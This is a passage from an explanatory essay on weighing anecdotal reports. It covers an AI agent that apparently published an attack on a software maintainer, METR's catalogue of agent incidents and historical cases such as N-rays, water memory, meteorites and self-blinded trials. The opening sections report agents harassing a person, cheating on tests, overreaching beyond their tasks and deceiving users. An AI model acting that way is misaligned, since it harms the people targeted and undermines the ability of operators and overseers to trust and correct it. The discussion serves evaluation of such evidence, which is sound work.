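The account's public activity is better evidence. Shambaugh's third Shamblog post about the incident shows that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours in. Software was almost certainly running it. But as with the regular posters on Moltbook, this doesn't rule out that someone told it what to write, which the operator could have done in a single message.

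Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh quoted in his fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a social experiment and said they had sent the agent only short messages, such as "respond how you want". They denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. (One quoted line reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.) The operator also released the agent's persona file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to let humans or AI bully it, but also not to be an asshole.

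| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The account proposed a change and Shambaugh closed it | GitHub's public record | Confirmed |
| The account published the attack and linked to it | The posts themselves, which many people saw | Confirmed |
| The account worked day and night for 59 hours | GitHub activity data, which anyone can download | Confirmed |
| A language model wrote the attack | Its style, speed and factual errors | Very likely |
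| The person who came forward controlled the agent | Their ability to post on its blog | Very likely |
| Nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh | The operator's statement, and comments by the agent | Unconfirmed |
| The agent was using this persona file at the time | Copies from the operator and the agent | Unconfirmed |

Shambaugh took the match between the two copies of the persona file as evidence that the agent had acted alone. But the operator could post on the agent's blog, so the copies aren't independent. Even if the file is genuine, the operator couldn't say when the line about not standing down was added, and the agent could edit the file.

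Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. That order seems right, since the agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. But the percentages are his own judgement. Improving on them much would require the model providers' records of the agent's calls, and one company's records wouldn't be enough because the operator had switched between several providers.

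*Scheming in the wild* claims more than this evidence supports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wrote that the agent acted outside its operator's intentions, but the main evidence for that is the operator's word. They also wrote that it acted outside its instructions, but the persona file included an instruction to push back when it thought it was right, so it may have been following them. The attack also wasn't covert, since the account published it and gave Shambaugh the link. The highest-scoring incident in the study therefore doesn't meet the study's definition of scheming.

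Shambaugh argued that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to most people, because easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. That's true for the people being harassed, but the degree of autonomy matters a lot to a researcher who wants to use the case as evidence of what agents do on their own.

### METR's catalogue

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built a much smaller list, partly from better records. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases so far in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, for which it had the transcripts and knew exactly what it had asked the agent to do. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

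METR graded each case on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its task and on what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. A screenshot could hardly support that finding, because it shows only the part of the log that the user chose to post.

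The catalogue isn't a random sample either. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests and picked the 18 that looked most interesting after a quick review. It also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have published more, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. A company's chance of publishing an incident plays the same role here as a user's chance of posting in the formula for reports.

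METR can find out how many times it ran each task in its own tests, so it could work out how often the agents cheated, which nobody can do from posts on X.

### How drug regulators use single reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients in the UK report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. A patient who gets a rash after starting a new drug doesn't have to prove that the drug caused it. The regulator treats the report as a suspicion and looks across many reports for a signal, which is a pattern that would justify a proper study.

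One way to find a signal is to compare shares. Suppose 40 of the 400 reports about a new drug mention a rash, or 10 percent, while only 2 percent of reports about other drugs do. Rashes are then five times as common in the new drug's reports, which is a good reason to investigate. The 10 percent figure doesn't mean a tenth of the drug's users get a rash, because people without side effects don't send reports. To measure the rate, researchers need to follow a known number of people who take the drug and count the rashes, then do the same for similar people who don't take it.

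For the posts on X, comparing shares would also work better than counting a monthly total. Suppose that deletions made up 30 percent of the incidents involving one coding agent and 10 percent of those involving the others. A general increase in posting about AI wouldn't explain the difference, because it would affect all the agents, but a viral story about that agent might, if it prompted other users to report their own deletions.

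For AI agents, the second stage has barely begun. The companies that run the models could take a random sample of real sessions and count how many contain an unapproved deletion. Shaffer Shane and colleagues look to developers' internal monitoring for these base rates. Outsiders can run experiments, as Wang and colleagues did with their simulated inbox. Their deletion rate applies only to that simulation, but unlike the 698 incidents from X, it comes with a known number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

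## N-rays, water memory and stones from the sky

Drug regulators treat a single report as a reason to look further. Scientists have sometimes believed a report too soon or dismissed it without checking. Two eminent French researchers, René Blondlot and Jacques Benveniste, announced effects that other laboratories said they had confirmed, but that disappeared in careful tests. Many scholars refused to believe villagers who correctly said that stones had fallen from the sky.

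### Judging brightness by eye

In 1903 Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. The claim was fairly ordinary, since physicists had discovered X-rays and several other kinds of radiation in the previous decade, but the details were stranger. According to Hines in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, all sorts of substances supposedly gave off the rays, but green wood and metal "anesthetized" with ether or chloroform did not. Within a year, researchers had claimed to confirm N-rays in at least 30 papers.

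To detect the rays, an observer sat in a dark room and watched a small electric spark or a line of phosphorescent paint, which was supposed to brighten slightly when the rays hit it. People are bad at judging small changes in a faint light, and someone who knows when the change should come can easily believe he has seen it. Many physicists outside France saw nothing. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, some of them met at a British Association conference and chose one of their number, Robert Wood, an American expert in optics, to go to Nancy.

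Wood spent about three hours in the laboratory in September 1904 and described the visit in a letter to Nature, which Hines reprints in full. He couldn't see any of the changes in brightness. When his hosts said his eyes weren't sensitive enough, he began testing whether they could see the changes themselves.

- He asked them to watch the screen in front of the spark and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they saw the screen brighten and darken while his hand was still.
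- An aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and an observer found its bright and dark lines by moving a strip of luminous paint. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the lines still seemed to be in the same places.
- He asked the experimenter and his assistant to tell from the paint which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong three times out of three and put this down to fatigue.
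- A steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face clearer. It worked just as well when Wood secretly used a piece of wood.

The prism test was the most damaging. Tiredness might make observers miss a real effect, but it can't explain how they found the lines in the right places when nothing was there to bend the rays. The three wrong answers about the prism's position are weaker evidence, because someone guessing between two options will get all three wrong one time in eight. Those answers do show that the observers couldn't see something they had described as obvious.

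Wood's report has some of the weaknesses of an amateur's. He arrived "in a doubting frame of mind", and nobody else recorded what happened. But he knew the correct answers, so any cues he gave, like those people gave Clever Hans, would probably have helped the observers answer correctly. Popular versions of the story are a little neater than his letter. In the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Wood asks Blondlot to repeat his observations after removing the prism. Wood's letter doesn't name Blondlot or the laboratory, and it covers the missing prism in half a sentence.

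Blondlot also had photographs of the spark with and without the rays, which look like more objective evidence. Wood watched his hosts make one. They built up the two images side by side from five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand after each exposure, and they knew which image was which. If they held the plate half a second longer on one side each time, that image would get 10 percent more light, and adding more exposures wouldn't correct this. The spark's brightness also varied by about 25 percent.

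Wood proposed a better test, in which one person would put one of two identical-looking screens in front of the spark, one that blocked N-rays and one that let them through, and keep a record. A second person would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place. Sometimes the first person would leave the same screen in for two or three exposures, so that the second couldn't assume it had changed. Wood suggested taking at least a dozen photographs. If the rays didn't exist, the chance of matching twelve photographs to the right screens would be 1 in 4,096.

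Wood's letter convinced most physicists. The historian M. Nye, whom Hines cites, found that the French Academy received only one more confirming account in the following years. Blondlot kept looking for N-rays even after he retired in 1909.

### An antibody diluted until none was left

Benveniste, an immunologist at France's national institute for medical research, studied basophils, a type of white blood cell involved in allergies. His test used a dye that turned only inactive basophils blue. If an untreated sample contained 100 blue cells and a treated one contained 50, about half the basophils in the treated sample had reacted.

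In the early 1980s, someone in Benveniste's laboratory found that an antibody still set off the cells at dilutions where it should have had no effect. *Human basophil degranulation triggered by very dilute antiserum against IgE* (1988), published in Nature, reported reactions at dilutions of up to 1 in 10<sup>120</sup>. Each tenfold dilution leaves a tenth of the molecules, so after about fifteen, a sample should contain less than one molecule on average. But instead of fading, the effect rose and fell across the whole range, with 40 to 60 percent of the cells reacting at each peak, provided that someone shook the tube hard at every step. The press called this the memory of water, and homeopaths, who treat patients with similarly diluted substances, were delighted.

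The Skeptic's *Is there antibody there?* reports that six other laboratories in four countries had repeated the experiments before publication. Nature's editor, John Maddox, also insisted on inspecting the laboratory. On 4 July 1988, four days after the paper came out, he arrived in Paris with Walter Stewart, a chemist who investigated scientific fraud, and James Randi, a stage magician.

The first experiments the visitors watched worked very well, but the staff knew which tubes contained the diluted antibody, so the visitors relabelled the tubes with a secret code. Stewart and Randi describe in the BBC's 2002 television programme *Homeopathy* how they covered the windows of a room with newspaper, wrote down the code, sealed it in an envelope and taped the envelope to the laboratory ceiling. When they opened it, they found that the effect had gone. Science Frontiers counts seven repetitions,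 four positive and three negative, and only the three negative ones were double-blind. If blinding made no difference, the chance that the three failures would be exactly the three double-blind repetitions would be 1 in 35.

The visitors also thought that the laboratory's earlier counts agreed too well. If drops of blood contain 100 blue cells on average, one drop may contain 90 and another 110 by chance. The standard deviation is about the square root of the average, or 10 cells here. Benveniste's repeated counts varied less than that. Someone who remembers the first count can get this result without meaning to cheat, by classifying doubtful cells in whichever way brings the second count closer to the first.

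### Benveniste's objections

Benveniste called the visit a witch-hunt. In *On the Role of Stage Magicians in Biological Research*, Benveniste and Jurgens ridicule Randi's role and complain that the visitors ignored four successful experiments because a fifth "didn't 'work'". They may have been counting the three blinded repetitions as one experiment. Randi's profession has no bearing on the result, since anyone could have coded the tubes. The four successes don't help their case much, because the staff knew what to expect.

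His complaint that the visitors had overworked his staff is a better objection. The blinded experiments came last, so the effects of blinding can't be separated from those of tiredness and stress, and Randi was doing magic tricks in the laboratory at the time. A longer visit, with blinded and open experiments in random order, would have avoided this problem. Maddox replied that everyone had agreed to the procedure beforehand, and that Benveniste objected only after it had failed.

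In *Benveniste Replies*, Benveniste argued that nobody would have questioned the same data if he had used a normal amount of antibody. He was probably right about that. Scientists sensibly demand more evidence for a claim that conflicts with most of chemistry, but that also means the same flaw can go unnoticed for years in ordinary results.

The blinded tests couldn't show whether anyone had cheated. Shneour (1989), in *The Benveniste Case*, noted that the visitors' report had carefully avoided suggesting fraud, and he thought people had answered the question of fraud too glibly. Randi did believe someone had tampered with the envelope on the ceiling. But Benveniste and Jurgens pointed out that the tampering would have happened before the failed experiment, and someone who had read the code inside should have been able to make it succeed.

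### Later attempts to repeat the results

Benveniste replied mainly with more blinded experiments, published in 1991. He said independent statisticians under Alfred Spira had designed and run them. According to Benveniste and Jurgens, the experiments confirmed the effect. Studies by other groups in 1992 and 1993 did not find it.

Francis Beauvais, who worked with Benveniste and co-authored the 1988 paper, later described a more general pattern in *Benveniste's Experiments Explained by a Non-Conventional Experimenter Effect* (2018). Blinded experiments gave the expected results when the team ran them in-house, but results no better than chance when an outside supervisor held the code. The cells still reacted in the supervised experiments, but as often to plain controls as to the supposedly active samples. This makes tiredness a less likely explanation, at least in those later tests, since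 careless work would not make plain water seem active. Beauvais rejects ordinary error and proposes a "quantum-like" link between the experimenters and the cells. A simpler explanation is that in-house blinding was easier to break by accident, because the people who knew the code worked alongside the people doing the experiment.

By the late 1990s Benveniste was claiming that he could record a molecule's signal on a computer and play it back to water. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had a team test this with a robot that picked the samples at random and kept their identity hidden. The team included Benveniste, a sceptic, a statistician and an expert in managing conflict. According to Beauvais, the testers saw some effects while members of Benveniste's laboratory were present, and none after they left. The team found no fault in the handling or blinding that would explain this, but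 couldn't rule one out. Jonas, Ives and colleagues (2006), in *Can specific biological signals be digitized?*, found no replicable effects.

The best evidence for Benveniste's claim came from Madeleine Ennis, a scientist at Queen's University Belfast who had started out sceptical. She took part in a trial across several European laboratories that used histamine instead of the antibody. A later paper on this work, *Histamine dilutions modulate basophil activation*, reports that very dilute histamine made basophils react less in a blinded study at four centres. Even the most concentrated of the dilutions contained only about one molecule of histamine in 1.7 million litres of water. In 2002 the BBC organised its own test, in which two scientists examined coded samples and did no better than chance at telling the histamine dilutions from water. Ennis objected that the BBC hadn't followed her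 procedure. That's a reasonable complaint about one failed test, but nobody has since found a version of the procedure that works reliably for independent researchers.

### Langmuir's symptoms

In December 1953 the chemist Irving Langmuir gave a talk, *Colloquium on Pathological Science*, about honest scientists who fool themselves. A recording and a transcript survive. Langmuir (1953) used N-rays as an example and listed symptoms he thought such cases shared. The table compares his list with both cases.

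| Symptom | N-rays | Water memory |
|---|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause makes little difference | Fits: a piece of wood worked as well as the steel file | Fits: peaks of similar size from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10<sup>120</sup> |
| The effect is close to the limit of detection, or needs very many measurements | Fits: Wood couldn't see it at all | Fits poorly: about half of the cells seemed to react |
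| Claims of great accuracy | Fits: lines located to 0.1 mm in a beam 3 mm wide | Fits: repeated counts agreed better than chance allows |
| Fantastic theories that contradict experience | Fits partly: new radiation was plausible, anaesthetised metal wasn't | Fits: water remembers what it once contained |
| Excuses made up on the spot to answer criticism | Fits: insensitive eyes, fatigue | Fits: contaminated water, electromagnetic interference, activity that "jumped" between tubes |
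| Supporters rise to about half, then fall away | Fits roughly: 30 papers in a year, then almost none | Fits poorly: few scientists ever accepted it, and homeopaths still do |

Langmuir drew up the list with N-rays in mind, so the close match isn't surprising. Water memory is a fairer test because it came 35 years after the list, and four of the six symptoms fit it well. The theory is especially hard to defend. *Against all odds*, a review of homeopathy, reports that water keeps a trace of its molecules' arrangement for only about 50 femtoseconds (50 millionths of a billionth of a second).

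Such a list is more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding what is true. Bauer (2014), in *Anomalistics, Pseudo-Science, Junk Science, Denialism*, argued that no universal and impartial formula can separate good science from bad, because everything depends on the details of the case. Critics of Langmuir's list similarly argue that sound discoveries can have most of the same symptoms when they are new. The first measurements of a real effect are often weak because nobody has built a good instrument for it yet. If the effect contradicts an accepted theory, the explanation will sound fantastic. When another laboratory fails to find the effect, the discoverer will suggest that the laboratory made a mistake, which is sometimes true.

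The last symptom has a more basic problem. Nobody can use it until the argument is over, because a correct theory also has to pass the point where half of the experts believe it.

Excuses are probably the most useful item on the list, because people can test them. If fatigue caused the wrong answers about the prism, the same observers should have answered correctly the next morning. *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (Rousseau, 1992) also treated explaining away negative results as part of how scientists delude themselves. The warning sign is a new excuse after each failure, with no attempt to check the previous one.

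### Why scholars doubted falling stones

Reports of stones from the sky would have done badly on Langmuir's list in 1790. Falls were rare, nobody could produce one on demand, and the idea conflicted with the accepted view that space beyond the Moon contained no small objects. The witnesses were usually peasants, and Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* notes that scholars often discounted their reports for this reason. Most of those who accepted that the stones had fallen thought they had formed in the atmosphere or come out of a volcano.

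There was a good reason the witnesses were so seldom scholars. RR0's *A Missed Connection* explains that people can see a fireball over several thousand square miles, whereas the stones come down in a much smaller area. Plenty of educated people had therefore seen fireballs, but hardly any had seen a stone land. This explanation was correct, though a sceptic could easily have taken it for one of Langmuir's excuses. Academies also rejected some of the stones themselves, which were the part of the evidence that didn't depend on anyone's word.

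In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a book arguing that meteorites came from space. He started with a 700-kilogram lump of iron that the naturalist Peter Simon Pallas had described. It was partly covered in a black crust and full of translucent crystals. According to Meteorite.fr, Chladni gathered every report he could find of similar objects and of falls. But Smithsonian Magazine points out that he had never visited the site of a fall or interviewed a witness, so he couldn't tell a careful account from a copied rumour. Several more stones fell over the next few years, and in 1801 astronomers found the first asteroid, Ceres, which suggested where such stones might come from, but many scholars remained unconvinced.

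### Biot at L'Aigle

On 26 April 1803, a fireball exploded above the town of L'Aigle in Normandy and scattered about 3,000 stones over the countryside. The French interior minister sent a young physicist, Jean-Baptiste Biot, to investigate. Biot wrote in *The Meteorite Report* that he went to verify whether the event had really happened.

According to Cambridge Blog's *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021), Biot first examined the local minerals and the things people made in the area, and found no rock formation that resembled the 37 kilograms of fallen stones. If the villagers had heard a loud noise and then noticed odd stones that were already there, he should have found more of the same rock nearby. The stones resembled ones that people had reported falling in other places.

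Then he took statements from witnesses who had little connection with each other, including travellers, coachmen and clergymen. Modern accounts disagree about which witnesses mattered most. Cambridge Blog attributes Biot's success to his use of educated witnesses rather than excited peasants, whereas Linda Hall Library describes hundreds of interviews with country people. He seems to have spoken to both. This made the evidence stronger, because a coachman passing through and a village priest had no obvious reason to tell the same false story.

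The map was probably Biot's best evidence. He marked where the stones had landed, and they filled an ellipse 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Ernst Chladni and Rocks from the Sky*. Its long axis ran parallel to the fireball's path, which he had worked out separately, from witnesses' accounts. The ellipse covered about 31 square kilometres, with roughly one stone per hectare, and each villager knew only about the stones near his own house. Even if the witnesses had talked to each other and exaggerated, they couldn't have arranged for their separate finds to line up with the fireball's path.

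Biot used no blinding and no control group. He chose whom to interview, and he knew what each answer would mean for the argument. His evidence that the stones had fallen was also stronger than his evidence that they came from space, since ruling out local rock and volcanoes doesn't prove the second claim. Still, most scientists accepted both conclusions.

The number of people who confirmed each claim doesn't explain why only the claim about falling stones survived. At least 30 papers supported Blondlot, and several other laboratories supported Benveniste. But many who confirmed N-rays, like Blondlot himself, judged faint lights by eye while knowing what they should see, so they could all make the same mistake. When Wood secretly changed what was in front of the observers, their reports stayed the same. When Maddox's team hid which tubes were which, Benveniste's effect disappeared. Biot could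 have asked leading questions, but the stones had landed before he arrived, and his expectations couldn't change where they lay or what they were made of.

Before 1803 it was reasonable to doubt a single village's report of stones falling from the sky, but much less reasonable to reject the stones without comparing them with the local rock, since that test didn't depend on trusting the villagers.

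## Citizen science and volunteers who blind themselves

The villagers around L'Aigle didn't have to be experts, because Biot mainly needed to know where each of them had found a stone. Citizen-science projects, in which volunteers collect or classify data for researchers, similarly rely on observations simple enough that someone else can check them or correct them for a known bias.

### Galaxies in a mirror

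Galaxy Zoo, a website launched in July 2007, showed volunteers pictures of galaxies and asked them to click one of six buttons, including one for clockwise spirals and one for anticlockwise spirals. An average of about 39 people voted on each galaxy. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) counted a galaxy as clearly classified if more than 80 percent of its votes agreed. That gave them 17,100 clockwise spirals and 18,471 anticlockwise ones.

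Unless the universe has a preferred direction of spin, about as many galaxies should spin one way as the other. With this many galaxies, chance would produce a difference of a few hundred at most, but the difference was 1,371. Either the volunteers had helped make a remarkable discovery or they shared a bias. The surplus was about the same among near and distant galaxies, which made a bias more likely.

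To test whether the surplus was real, the team added mirror images of 91,303 galaxies to the website. Mirroring turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so a real surplus should reverse direction, while one caused by volunteers' bias should not. The team also collected new votes on unmirrored black-and-white copies at the same time. They couldn't use the original votes for comparison because volunteers' voting habits changed slightly from month to month, especially after a newsletter.

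| | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of votes, unmirrored | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Average share of votes, mirrored | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Clearly classified in a random sample, unmirrored | 839 | 923 |
| Clearly classified in the same sample, mirrored | 864 | 905 |
| Clearly classified both ways round | 739 | 739 |

The surplus stayed anticlockwise, so it came from the volunteers or the website. When the team kept only the galaxies that passed the 80 percent rule both ways round, the surplus disappeared, although the exact tie is partly luck. A small real surplus remains possible, because the test could only rule out a difference of more than 2.1 percent of the total. The volunteers had reported a difference of 3.9 percent.

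The volunteers probably hadn't recorded the wrong direction for many galaxies, since about 35 strangers would all have had to press the same wrong button. More likely, anticlockwise spirals were slightly easier to recognise or to click on, so a few more of them reached the 80 percent threshold. The team never found out which. More volunteers wouldn't have fixed the problem, because they would have shared the bias.

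*Does the Universe Have a Handedness?* (2008) objected that the team's correction assumed the same bias for all galaxies, although the direction of a large, bright spiral is much easier to see. Replacing people with software doesn't guarantee a fair result. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) used a program to classify the galaxies and got a stronger signal from the mirrored images than from the originals, which shouldn't happen if the program treats both directions alike.

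An operator who asks a language model to judge transcripts can run a similar test. If the model picks the second of two transcripts as showing more independence, the operator can swap them and ask again. If the model again picks whichever transcript comes second, it is responding to the order.

### Lists that include the starlings

eBird collects lists of birds from volunteers around the world. By March 2019 they had spent roughly 44.3 million hours on them, according to La Sorte and Somveille (2020). Volunteers decide where to go and for how long, but they record the time spent and the distance travelled. They also state whether the list is complete, meaning that it includes every species they identified. If a complete list has no starlings, the birdwatcher didn't find or recognise any. On an incomplete list, he may have left them out because starlings are boring.

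Here is an invented week in which a birdwatcher keeps complete lists and also posts his highlights online:

| Day | Hours | Complete list | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 12 starlings, 1 kingfisher | Kingfisher |
| Tuesday | 1 | 9 starlings | – |
| Wednesday | 2 | 20 starlings | – |
| Thursday | 1 | 11 starlings, 1 kingfisher | Kingfisher |

The complete lists give 2 kingfishers in 5 hours, or 0.4 an hour, and about 10 starlings an hour. From the highlights alone, kingfishers would seem more common than starlings. If he goes out for 10 hours the next week and sees 4 kingfishers, he will post twice as many highlights, but the rate will still be 0.4 an hour.

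Complete lists still depend on the person who makes them. eBird's *What does 'birding was your primary purpose' mean?* tells volunteers that they don't have to be experts as long as they do their best. A beginner will miss birds that an expert would identify from a distant call. The lists therefore measure how often people detect a species, which isn't quite the same as how common it is. Researchers reduce the problem by filtering the lists and including effort in their statistical models.

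Unusual reports also go to a reviewer. Marie Hosch, who reviews records in Florida, told 10,000 Birds that in winter she often handles five or more a day and sometimes asks for second opinions on difficult ones. Review should catch many of the mistakes that lead to unusual reports, but it will probably miss cases where someone confuses two common sparrows.

The equivalent for an agent would be a daily record of how long it ran, how many tasks it had, and how often it did each thing on a fixed list, including any zeros.

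### The Hastings Rarities

Between 1892 and 1930, collectors around Hastings, on the south coast of England, reported an extraordinary number of rare birds, including 16 kinds that nobody had otherwise recorded in Britain by 1962. Nobody had recorded the effort behind these famous reports. The BTO, a British ornithological charity, explains that they rested mostly on skins rather than on descriptions of living birds. Many of the birds had passed through the shop of a local taxidermist, George Bristow, and some ornithologists suspected that someone had imported them dead.

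In *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities* (1962), the statistician John Nelder looked for signs of a problem in the records themselves. He divided 1,015 occurrences of rare birds in Kent and Sussex into six groups by area (Hastings, the rest of Sussex and the rest of Kent) and period (1895–1924 and 1925–1954). One of the six groups was under suspicion. He also sorted the birds into three classes of rarity, using the number of English records in a standard handbook.

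| | Rarest (under 20 records) | Rare (20–99) | Less rare (not counted in the handbook) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings, 1895–1924 | 243 (47%) | 108 (21%) | 165 (32%) | 516 |
| The other five groups | 125 (25%) | 119 (24%) | 255 (51%) | 499 |

Nelder had picked Hastings because of its large total, so testing whether 516 was too many would have been bound to make it look unusual. He compared the mix of birds instead. If the mix had been the same everywhere, Hastings would have had about 187 of the rarest kind, not 243. He measured the mismatch across the whole table with the chi-squared statistic, which came to 57.4. Chance alone would push it above 6 only 5 percent of the time. The other five groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

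The Hastings records were odd in other ways too. Among the rarest birds, 25 percent of the Hastings occurrences involved more than one bird, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. The best year in the early Hastings records had 27 occurrences of these birds, while the best year there after the Second World War had five, even though birdwatching had boomed.

The comparison with other places and periods made some innocent explanations less likely. If Hastings were just a very good place for rare birds, it should have stayed one after 1924. More birdwatchers would increase the total, but in Kent the total more than doubled between the two periods and the mix hardly changed. Nelder concluded that the case for a thorough investigation was strong. An accompanying paper in the journal British Birds proposed deleting 595 records.

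Nelder's figures are good evidence that the Hastings records were different, but they can't show fraud. *A reassessment of issues surrounding the Hastings Rarities* (2021) points out that Hastings had an unusual group of competing collectors and a taxidermist who encouraged local men to bring him unfamiliar birds. Nelder had also counted published records rather than birds. Collectors in Hastings may not have bothered to publish the less rare species, which would raise the share of the rarest ones without anyone lying. This is the same problem as with highlights, and Nelder couldn't measure it, though he had considered something similar and thought it unlikely. Selective publication also doesn't easily explain why so many of the rarest birds turned up in twos and threes.

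According to the reassessment, 118 of the rejected records date from the First World War, when importing dead birds would have been very difficult, and local ornithologists had inspected 283 of the 542 rejected specimens while they were fresh or newly mounted. Those who wrote the accompanying paper later conceded that nearly half of the records could be genuine. The statistics were therefore a good reason to distrust the collection as a whole, but ornithologists couldn't use them to tell which records were genuine.

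Nobody can now recheck how Nelder sorted the records either. He wrote that he was depositing the full list at an institute in Oxford, but recent searches there did not find it.

### Volunteers who hid the drug from themselves

Nelder had to work with records other people had made decades earlier. Volunteers who are still taking part can do much better, even when testing something they believe in. Microdosing means regularly taking a small amount of a psychedelic such as LSD, usually a tenth to a fifth of a normal dose. Many users report that it makes them happier and more creative, but they generally expect it to. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021) taught users to test it at home with their own drugs.

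The volunteers put microdoses into opaque capsules and left identical capsules empty as placebos. They then packed eight envelopes, each with enough capsules for a week. Four envelopes held only placebos, and the other four each held two microdoses, with placebos for the remaining days. Every envelope contained a QR code, which people can't read by eye but can scan with a phone.

Next, the volunteers had to lose track of which envelope was which. According to Cameron (2021), *Asking questions of psychedelic microdosing*, they put the envelopes in pairs into four larger ones, each holding either two microdose weeks or two placebo weeks, then shuffled these and drew two. A simple draw would have produced one of each kind two times out of three, so the researchers used extra codes and random numbers to give every volunteer an equal chance of four microdose weeks, four placebo weeks, or two of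 each.

The volunteers opened one envelope a week, scanned its code and took the capsules. The researchers could tell from the code what the capsules contained, but the volunteers couldn't. They filled in questionnaires throughout, and on each day they took a capsule, they guessed whether it had contained the drug.

Of the 1,630 people who signed up, 240 started and 191 finished. After four weeks, the microdose group reported better well-being, mindfulness and life satisfaction and less paranoia. Any one of them might have written a convincing blog post about it, but the placebo group also improved, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. On well-being, the microdose group scored 2.5 points higher than the placebo group, about 1 percent of the scale, with a margin of error of 5.6 points.

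One man who thought he had felt more focused and seen more vivid colours later opened his unused envelopes and found all eight microdoses still in them.

### What the guesses explain

On the days themselves, volunteers rated their energy slightly higher after a microdose (60.7 on average) than after a placebo (55.3), and their mood and creativity were slightly better too. But they could often tell what they had taken. The clearer sign of this was that they identified the microdoses better than chance. Their overall accuracy of 72 percent is weaker evidence, because only a quarter of the packed capsules contained the drug. Someone who guessed at random in the same proportions would be right about 63 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and someone who always said "placebo" would be right 75 percent of the time.

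Across days with the same guess, the drug made no significant difference to anything the volunteers reported except how strongly they felt its effects. Volunteers who guessed "microdose" gave significantly better ratings in 21 of 22 comparisons between days with the same kind of capsule.

The volunteers guessed after filling in the questionnaires, so believing they had taken the drug could have made them feel better, or feeling better could have made them believe they had taken it. Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, found that 55 percent had based their guess mainly on physical sensations such as muscle tension, and only 23 percent on mental benefits. This suggests that expectations caused much of the improvement, though the volunteers gave their reasons afterwards.

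The 2023 paper also simulated trials with a weak blind. The drug had no effect, but 70 percent of patients guessed their treatment correctly, and those who thought they had the drug expected to benefit. An ordinary analysis wrongly found an effect in 78 percent of the trials. The researchers then developed a correction that resamples the data as if only half of the guesses had been right, which cut the false positives to 3 percent. When they applied it to the first week of the real study, only the effect on energy remained, at about 60 percent of its original size. But the correction assumes that people recognise the drug from its side effects. If they recognise it because it is helping them, the correction can remove a real benefit.

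The study had other weaknesses. The researchers couldn't check the drugs or confirm that people followed the instructions, and most of the volunteers were healthy enthusiasts. Cameron points out that all the volunteers had taken psychedelics before, and that the effects of a full dose may last for years. Polito (2022), in *Is Microdosing Just Placebo?*, argued that benefits might need a longer course or appear only in people with a particular illness. *Is microdosing a placebo?* (2024) reviewed 19 placebo-controlled studies and concluded that it is too early to tell.

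These are fair objections to the claim that microdosing does nothing for anyone, but they do less to weaken the narrower conclusion that healthy enthusiasts shouldn't expect much from a month of it beyond a placebo effect. Two more recent double-blind studies of psilocybin, published in 2026, also support that conclusion. According to *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, they kept their blinding fairly well and found no reliable improvement in well-being or creativity.

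### A self-blinded test of an agent

Self-blinding is easier with an agent than with a drug, because a script can do the packing and shuffling. Suppose an operator suspects that the line "You're becoming someone" in OpenClaw's default persona file makes his agent more likely to ignore instructions. He makes a second version of the file with a neutral line of the same length and changes nothing else. Then he could proceed like this:

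1. He writes down what will count as ignoring an instruction and decides to do twenty runs.
2. A script lists ten runs with each version, shuffles the list and stores it without showing it to him.
3. For each run, the script starts a fresh copy of the agent, installs the assigned file and sends the same prepared tasks.
4. When all the runs have finished, the script removes the persona file and the dates from the transcripts and numbers them in a new random order.
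5. The operator scores every transcript. He also guesses which version it came from, and notes how confident he is and what gave it away.
6. He publishes the scores and guesses, and only then has the script reveal the list.

The random order also protects the test against unannounced updates to the model, since an update partway through will probably affect some runs of both kinds.

The microdosers couldn't read their codes because the researchers had the key. An operator who wrote the script can open the list whenever he likes, so it's better to have a friend keep it. He can also publish a hash of the list before the first run, to show that he didn't change the list later. But there are only 184,756 ways to arrange ten runs of each kind, so a computer could recover the list almost immediately by hashing them all and finding the match. To prevent this, the script should add a long random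 string to the list before hashing it. These steps help keep an honest operator's expectations from affecting his results, though they wouldn't stop someone who wants to cheat.

### When the operator can tell

The blind will fail if the two versions behave in obviously different ways. Nobody could mistake the Moltbook agent told to speak rarely for the one told to explain things. Two models may differ in the phrases they use most, and a volunteer may recognise a cheaper or faster model from the bill or the speed of its replies. The agent can also reveal its instructions by quoting the persona file in its context. The script can search the transcripts for these quotations, but it can't remove the agent's writing style.

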